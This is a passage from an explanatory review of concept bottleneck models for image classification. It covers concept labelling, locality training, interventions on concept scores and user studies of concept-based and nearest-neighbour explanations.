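The quality of the labels depended heavily on the images. On the bird photographs in CUB, 97% of Grounding DINO's detections were correct, and it found 90% of the concepts present. On celebrity faces, the figures were 56% and 54%. On Shapes3D, a set of simple generated scenes, they were 18% and 64%, compared with 32% and 30% for CLIP. The bird figures may overstate how well Grounding DINO recognizes concepts. If the researchers followed VLG-CBM in searching each photograph only for concepts listed for its species, the species label had already ruled out many wrong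 concepts.

They then trained CBMs on these labels. In the table, the first number in each cell is the final answer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The second measures how well the concept scores separate images with a concept from images without it. A perfect score is 1 for both.

| Model | Shapes3D | Faces | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.91 |
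| Label-free CBM | 0.96, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.79 |

The paper calls its concept measure an area under the ROC curve, for which random guessing normally gives 0.5. A value such as 0.25 would then mean that the detector usually scores examples without the concept higher than examples with it. That seems unlikely, so the researchers may have rescaled the measure. It's safest to use these numbers only to compare models.

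On that basis, Label-free CBM made nearly the same predictions on the birds as the model with human labels, even though its concepts were much worse. On the faces, its predictions were better than that model's, though its concepts were again worse. VLG-CBM did well on bird concepts, which fits the idea that its labels are reliable on familiar photographs. But its face concepts were poor, even though faces are familiar too.

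The labelling models in these experiments are now old. Debole and colleagues expected larger models to label better but left testing this to future work, partly because of the cost of running them on a whole training set.

### Training a model to look in the right place

If a concept predictor relies on the wrong part of an image, we can try to train it to use the right part. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this without human labels. It cuts each image into patches and uses CLIP to find which concepts fit each patch best. With CLIP's help, it also learns one typical pattern of features per concept and maps where in the image that pattern appears. A penalty then pushes each concept's score to depend on the patches where its pattern is strongest.

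To test the model, Jeon and colleagues marked the location of parts such as wings and beaks. They checked whether the area that most affected a concept's score included the right part, then blacked out the part and measured how much of the score was left. GPT-4o judged whether the concepts with the largest contributions were really in the picture. These are the results on CUB:

| Model | Area includes the part | Score left after blacking out the part | Top concepts really present | Species accuracy |
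|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 65.3% | 87.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 53.8% | 90.4% | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Locality-aware CBM | 72.4% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 75.2% |

VLG-CBM was the worst of the three at locating concepts, although it is the only one trained on boxes drawn around them. It can still use parts of a full photograph outside the box to detect a concept.

The locality-aware model improved most on photographs of cars, where its area included the right part 71.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for Label-free CBM. But the deletion test on birds leaves considerable doubt about whether the model's concept scores depend on the named part. When the part was removed, the average score fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.68, as calculated from the reported ratio and difference, and a typical user would still read 0.68 as "present".

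Training a model to mark the right region can also make it more accurate. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), a measure of how much of the model's activation falls inside the lesion rose from 0.149 to 0.815 with location training. The training directly rewards activation inside the lesion, so the other results are more informative. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.741 to 0.771 for the concepts and from 0.869 to 0.892 for the diagnosis. A network with no concepts scored 0.874 on the diagnosis.

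Gains are smaller when researchers only refine the maps that CLIP already provides. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) separates the part of a map that belongs to the object from the rest, which raised the share of correctly assigned pixels for ImageNet concepts by about one percentage point. According to the paper, accurate maps aren't enough to make a CBM reliable.

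Saralajew and colleagues replaced the usual network with one that computes each feature from a single patch at most 33 pixels wide, so that no feature could draw on the rest of the image. A separate classifier could identify 72% of species from the usual network's concept scores. With the small patches it identified 43%, not far above the 37.5% identified from the workers' marks. Most of the species information beyond what the marks contained had apparently come from outside the relevant patch.

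Even so, many scores for body, wing and tail concepts came from patches showing the head. A model restricted to one patch can still use the wrong patch, and training on labels shared by a whole species does not favor the tail. This suggests that the labels contribute to the problem as much as the network does. To learn that "white tail" refers to the tail, a model needs photographs in which the tail differs from what the rest of the bird would predict, or in which the tail is hidden and labeled as hidden.

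### What happens to contributions and neighbours

If a model detects "white tail" from the bird's head, a chart shows the concept's exact contribution to the prediction, but the reason it gives is false. This error matters most for unusual birds, such as a young one whose tail hasn't yet turned white. People are also most likely to want an explanation for these birds.

A long chart can also make the evidence look more varied than it is. If the scores for the tail, wings and belly all come from the head, a reader may count one piece of evidence as three.

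Margeloiu and colleagues compared the importance of concepts in different bird models. For a linear layer, the method they used multiplies each concept's weight by the difference between its value and a baseline. The importances in a label predictor given the true concepts explained 47% of the variation in those of a sequentially trained CBM and 24% for a jointly trained one. Some difference is inevitable because the first predictor receives zeros and ones, while those in the CBMs receive logits. But the importances in the two CBMs also shared only 7% of their variation with each other, although both models predict from the same named concepts.

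If a "white tail" detector responds to a bird's head, two birds with similar heads can match on "white tail" whatever their tails look like. The nearest training examples are therefore not independent evidence that the concept score is correct, because the same error affects both.

Nearest training examples are especially deceptive when the concepts are random. Enough random scores roughly preserve the distances between images in the network's feature space, so each image keeps roughly the same nearest neighbours. The model would show a woodpecker next to other woodpeckers, and a reader could reasonably believe they were matched on "red head" and "striped breast", even though the scores under those names were random.

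Because the explanation includes pictures, a reader can check whether the named part is visible in the new photograph and in its neighbours. If the tail is behind a branch and "white tail" still scores 0.9, the score came from something other than the tail. CUB records which parts are visible in each photograph, so researchers could run this check on the whole dataset and report how confident a model is about parts that aren't visible.

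## Changing concepts to test an explanation, and what users gain from it

If a chart shows that "red head" decided a prediction, changing the red-head score should change the prediction. Anyone can test this on a CBM by changing the score by hand, which is called an intervention. Interventions can also correct wrong concept scores. In many published tests, a program makes these corrections, always using the right values. The gains are much smaller when people make the corrections.

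### How to overwrite a score

The value that replaces a concept score depends on the kind of score. In Koh and colleagues' knee model, the concept scores use the same scale as the radiologists' labels, so if the model scores bone spurs at 0.8 and a radiologist reads them as 2, the score becomes 2. If the score is a probability, it becomes 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it's absent.

A logit has no highest or lowest value, so there is no obvious number for "present". Koh and colleagues look at the concept's logits across the training images and use the 95th percentile for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". In the bird model from the first section, "streaked breast" had a logit of −1 and the model predicted a woodpecker. Suppose a birder can see streaks. The new probabilities depend on where the 95th percentile happens to lie:

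| Logit for "streaked breast" | Red-headed woodpecker | House finch | Song sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, as predicted | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 0.5, if that is the 95th percentile | 0.265 | 0.721 | 0.013 |
| 3, if that is the 95th percentile | 0.002 | 0.980 | 0.018 |

The correction favours the finch either way, but the model is much more confident with the higher value. Percentiles can also fail for rare concepts. If only 2% of the training birds had a streaked breast, even a perfect detector's 95th percentile would fall among birds without one, so marking the concept as "present" could set its logit to a negative value.

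With a linear label predictor, changing the score of concept $j$ from $s_j$ to $\tilde s_j$ changes the logit of class $k$ by

$$\Delta\ell_k=w_{kj}\,(\tilde s_j-s_j)$$

With a linear label predictor, setting a score to its baseline removes exactly that concept's contribution, so the result of an intervention always matches a correctly calculated chart. An intervention would reveal the error in a chart like SurvCBM's, which multiplies the coefficients by numbers the model never uses. With a non-linear label predictor, such as the small network in the knee model, an intervention also shows effects that nobody could read from the weights.

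### What an intervention tests

An intervention changes the model's score for a concept, not the concept in the real world, as Koh and colleagues' swelling example showed. It supports counterfactual explanations such as "if the model had not scored the joint space as narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis".

Overwriting a score also skips the concept predictor. If a "white tail" detector responds to the bird's head, lowering the white-tail score still changes the prediction as expected from the chart, so the test doesn't reveal the error. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which presents synthetic benchmarks for CBMs, also describes interventions on the image itself. If a detector misses the dots in a picture, the user can enhance them digitally until it detects them. Repainting the tail in a photograph would test the tail detector in the same way, although a clumsy edit might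 change the network's output for unrelated reasons.

Changing one concept score can produce a combination that never occurred in training. If a user sets "wing is black" to 1 but leaves "wing is red" at 0.9, the scores may describe a wing that no training bird had, and we can then learn little about either colour from the prediction. Koh and colleagues avoid this in their bird experiments by changing related concepts together, so correcting the wing colour sets all the wing-colour concepts.

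### Corrections by a program that knows the answer

To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their labels. In the knee task, they corrected concepts in a fixed order chosen using held-out data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Since most of the corrections came from a single radiologist's readings, they see this as a hint that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, though they add that showing this would take studies with people.

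How much the corrections helped depended on how the researchers had built the model:

- The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others without corrections, but the best once all ten concepts were correct. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, so corrected scores look like its training data.
- A joint model with too little weight on the concepts ($\lambda$ = 0.01 on the knees) got slightly *worse* when it received the true values. Its scores had drifted away from the concepts, and its label predictor had adapted to the drift.
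- Models with a linear label predictor benefited less than those with a small network, although they had been about as accurate beforehand.

Koh and colleagues can't explain the result for linear models. The severity grade may not be a weighted sum of the ten findings. A linear layer would then predict the grade poorly even from perfect concepts, and errors in the predicted concepts could hide this weakness before the corrections. The result is awkward for contribution charts, which are simplest to calculate for linear layers.

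On the birds, the model needed corrections to several groups of concepts before its accuracy rose much. The researchers picked the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified. They also trained a joint model that passes on probabilities, which avoids the arbitrary percentiles. This model responded better to corrections, but its error without them was 0.224 instead of 0.199.

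Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these bird results are optimistic, because their experiment assumes that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike. They skipped concepts that weren't visible in the photograph, but the "true" values still come from a list for the correct species, so every correction gives the model a little information about the answer.

This problem is worse in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), where the bottleneck is a written caption that a text classifier reads. For the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, the researchers added the top-ranked concept of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on photographs of flowers. The classifier evidently responds to the concepts, but a user who doesn't already know the flower wouldn't know which concept to add. A fairer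 test would be to add something a person had noticed in the photograph.

Raising many scores might also improve accuracy regardless of which concepts they belong to. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a control for this. The researchers raise the scores of all the concepts present in an image, then repeat the test after shuffling which label belongs to which score. The shuffled version raises just as many scores per image, so any advantage of the unshuffled version must come from matching concepts to the right scores.

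### Corrections on noisy images

Users may most want to correct a model when the image is unusual, such as a grainy x-ray that a doctor can still read. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested interventions on images with scattered black and white specks, blurring and other changes absent from the training data.

As the researchers corrected more of a plain CBM's concepts, its accuracy on noisy images approached its accuracy on clean ones, because nothing from the image reaches the label predictor once someone has overwritten every concept score.

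Concept embedding models behaved differently. They represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the predicted probability $\hat p_i$:

$$\hat c_i=\hat p_i\,c_i^{+}(x)+(1-\hat p_i)\,c_i^{-}(x)$$

A user who marks the concept as present sets $\hat p_i$ to 1, which leaves only $c_i^{+}(x)$. Noise in the image $x$ still affects this vector. Even with every concept corrected, these models did much worse on noisy images than on clean ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, and they also found it in other models that let information bypass the concepts.

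Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a pair of fixed vectors, $\bar c_i^{+}$ and $\bar c_i^{-}$, and adds a part that depends on the image:

$$c_i^{\pm}=\bar c_i^{\pm}+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty of the concept prediction, from 0 to 1. When the predicted probability of a concept is 0.99, the image-dependent part keeps 92% of its strength. At 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it drops to zero. Noisy images make the concept predictions less certain, so the model relies more on the fixed vectors.

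The extra information is worth a lot on clean images when the list of concepts is short. These are the accuracies without any corrections:

| Model | CUB, a quarter of the concepts | AwA2, a tenth of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 56.5% | 76.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 74.5% | 88.7% |

With concept corrections on noisy images, MixCEM outperformed the concept embedding model by up to about 48% in the AwA2 test. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose as a minimum standard that a corrected model should do at least as well as the best classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. MixCEM usually met this standard, except on CIFAR-10 and briefly on celebrity faces, where the concept labels are unreliable. Corrections didn't always restore the accuracy it had on clean images, and an expert can't correct a concept that the noise hides from them too.

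The noise test helps readers of explanations check any model that can use information besides the named concepts. If someone fixes all those concepts and the prediction still changes with the noise, the concepts can't account for the whole prediction.

### When people see the concepts

Bogani and colleagues' two studies of emails and sparrows are the largest test of whether a CBM helps people decide. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four levels of support for classifying ten items. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. Everyone got eight items that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong, so the model's accuracy was 80%.

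| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

People classified the emails more accurately with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three didn't differ significantly from one another. But when the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts classified 68% of the emails correctly, compared with 55% of people who saw only the label. Judging by the totals, both groups got about 87% right when the model was right, so the concepts helped people reject the model's mistakes without lowering their accuracy on the other emails.

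On the bird photographs, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support. Neither group differed significantly from the label-only group, so this doesn't show that concepts are better than a label alone. The gains came from photographs that the model classified correctly, where people's accuracy was 74% without support and 89% to 90% with concepts.

The results for birds the model mislabelled are more worrying. The rounded totals imply that people without support identified roughly 69% of those photographs correctly, compared with roughly 50% for people who saw concepts they couldn't change. These figures could be off by several points, and the study found no significant differences between the groups on these photographs. But they don't suggest that seeing the concepts protected people from the model's mistakes on birds the way it did on emails.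 Perhaps wrong concepts are more persuasive to people who know little about birds.

The conditions were favourable to the model because Bogani and colleagues checked the labels by hand and chose bird photographs in which all six concepts were visible, so participants did not see the hidden legs and tails that are common in CUB.

### Did changing the concepts help?

People were more likely to change a concept the model had got wrong than one it had got right. On the birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On the emails, they changed 22% and 9%. They still left most wrong concepts unchanged, and about a third of the people who could change concepts never did (30 of 86 on the birds and 31 of 87 on the emails).

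On the bird task, participants who changed at least one concept reached 86% accuracy, significantly above the 79% of the label-only group. But this comparison is affected by self-selection, because the 86% leaves out the people who never changed a concept, who by subtraction scored about 77%. Some of them may have been less careful. The label-only group presumably had careless members too, but they had no concepts to change, so the researchers couldn't identify them, and the 79% includes them.

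Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference on the emails. That is some evidence, but care may help more when people have to inspect an unfamiliar bird than when they read an email.

Comparing the full groups avoids this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to either change concepts or only look at them. Those who could change concepts scored 83%, and those who could only look at them scored 82%. Even if the whole difference came from the 65% who used the option, their scores would have risen by about 1.5 points. Participants were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and on 79% of the rest, but they may have made changes in the photographs where the concepts were easiest to see.

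Changing concepts also affected trust. Compared with people who saw only labels, those who had changed concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a human novice. This isn't necessarily bad, because they had probably noticed some of the system's mistakes.

### Doctors and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested CBMs with two groups. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a model that used 22 concepts. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the value of the player's hand.

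Blackjack players who saw concepts chose better moves than those who saw only the advice. With the more accurate of two models, they made the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6%. The evidence is modest, because the p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test and the study ran many tests. Being able to change the concepts brought no significant gain for players or doctors. The doctors who changed them were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

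The study also found that people's corrections often made the concept scores more accurate, but improved the model's answers only for the weaker blackjack model, which the researchers had trained on cards of a different design. A program that corrects concepts in a well-chosen order produces much larger gains. People made only two or three changes per case, often just to see what would happen.

The doctors also seemed to trust the model too much. Those who changed no concepts agreed with it 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images.

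Bogani and colleagues criticise several parts of this study. It had only 13 blackjack players per condition, and they had to use sliders to change yes-or-no facts. All the doctors had the full set of concepts and controls, so the study can't separate the effect of the concepts from that of the label. No group worked without support. Each blackjack player played an unaided game, but it was always the first of 15, so any later improvement could also come from practice.

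Editing concepts seems to help more when users are the authority on them, as they are on what they want to read, than when they may be unsure of the right answer, such as whether a sparrow's eyebrow counts as "warm-colored". Furby and colleagues describe an earlier recommender of text documents, inspired by CBMs, in which people edited the concepts the system had assigned. These edits improved the recommendations by 20% to 47%.

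### How many concepts people can use

Six concepts fit on a screen, but many CBMs have hundreds. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts on 125 online participants, who had to recognise the concepts in images and predict the model's output from a weighted sum of them. According to Furby and colleagues, participants preferred to see no more than 32 concepts, even if the model used more.

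A preference doesn't measure how many concepts people can use well, and 32 may be too many for a quick decision. Label-free CBM already lists about that many for a single ImageNet class. In response to the preference result, Bogani and colleagues later built models with only six concepts, and Furby and colleagues put theirs in a scrollable list so that fewer were visible at first.

### When people see the nearest training images

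The controlled studies of nearest examples mostly use ordinary image classifiers, which don't predict from neighbours. These studies therefore test whether the examples help people, not whether the examples explain how the classifier calculated its prediction.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people images with the model's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some people also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, and others saw a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to the prediction. The researchers had altered a third of the images almost invisibly to fool the network, and another third were natural images it had misclassified.

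| What people saw | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| The same, with three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |
| The same, with a heatmap (range of three kinds) | 72.1% to 73.9% | 56.7% to 61.7% |

The nearest training examples helped people on ImageNet but hurt them on the dog images, apparently because the examples came from the class the model predicted. When the model called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see the mistake. But when the model confused two similar dog breeds, the examples looked like the dog in the picture, and people accepted the wrong label.

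The bad result on dogs came from the altered images. On natural dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown nearest neighbours were right 82.9% of the time, more often than any other group or the model alone (81.1%). In a small test on ImageNet images, 11 machine-learning researchers also did better with neighbours (76.7%) than with heatmaps (68.0%).

Showing people the nearest training examples can make a model's mistake look reasonable. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an experiment by Kenny and colleagues in which people judged a network's classifications of handwritten digits. Those who saw the nearest examples rated its errors as "less incorrect" than those who did not. This is a fair response to the explanation if a sloppy 4 does look like the 9s in the training data, but the label is still wrong.

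In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues asked people to predict whether a classifier would label an image correctly. Seeing the image's neighbours in the network's feature space improved their predictions, but it also seemed to influence how they classified the image themselves. A person checking the model may therefore start to repeat its mistakes.

### Showing neighbours from several classes

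Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *PCNN* that people in the user study of *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) accepted wrong bird labels up to 81.5% of the time.

The *PCNN* researchers tried a simple change. Instead of five neighbours from the predicted species, they showed one from each of the five most probable species. In a test with 60 people, this raised accuracy at judging the labels from 54.6% to 64.6%:

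| Neighbours shown | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 22.3% | 91.0% |
| One from each of five species | 49.3% | 79.8% |

People who saw neighbours from several species caught more than twice as many errors as people who saw neighbours from one species, but they also rejected more correct labels. Which effect matters more depends on how often the model is wrong. The study used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, but the model was right on 88.6% of all test birds. At that rate, people who saw several species would judge about 76% of the labels correctly, and people who saw one species would judge about 83% correctly. Accepting every label would do better than either. If people behaved the same way at every error rate, those who saw several species would judge more labels correctly only if the model were wrong more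 than about 29% of the time.

They can still be useful, since missing a wrong diagnosis may do far more harm than rechecking a right one. But a ten-point gain in a balanced test can become a loss in ordinary use.

### Examples against contributions

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared examples with explanations based on the input's features. The model was right on 62.5% of the cases. With examples, people did better than either people or the model alone on both tasks. With feature-based explanations they didn't, and when the model was wrong they did worse than people without AI. The study used input features rather than a CBM's concepts, so the result may not apply to concept-based explanations.

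*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* directly compared concepts with examples. Three groups of participants saw weighted concepts, and another group saw ten images for which the model predicts a particular class. However, those images illustrate a class and aren't the nearest neighbours of the case in question.

Asking users what they think of an explanation is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In Chiaburu and colleagues' survey of 34 participants, about 62% said the bee explanations, which combine concepts with nearest training examples, helped them understand causal relationships, but the explanations had made little difference to accuracy.

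No published study seems to have shown people a CBM's concept contributions and the nearest training cases for the same predictions and compared their decisions. Such a study would modestly extend Bogani and colleagues' experiment. One group would see the label, another the contributions, a third the training cases with the closest concept scores, and a fourth both explanations. The mix of right and wrong predictions should match the model's real error rate. All participants should have to look at any explanation they are given before answering, so that careless participants don't drop out of only one group.
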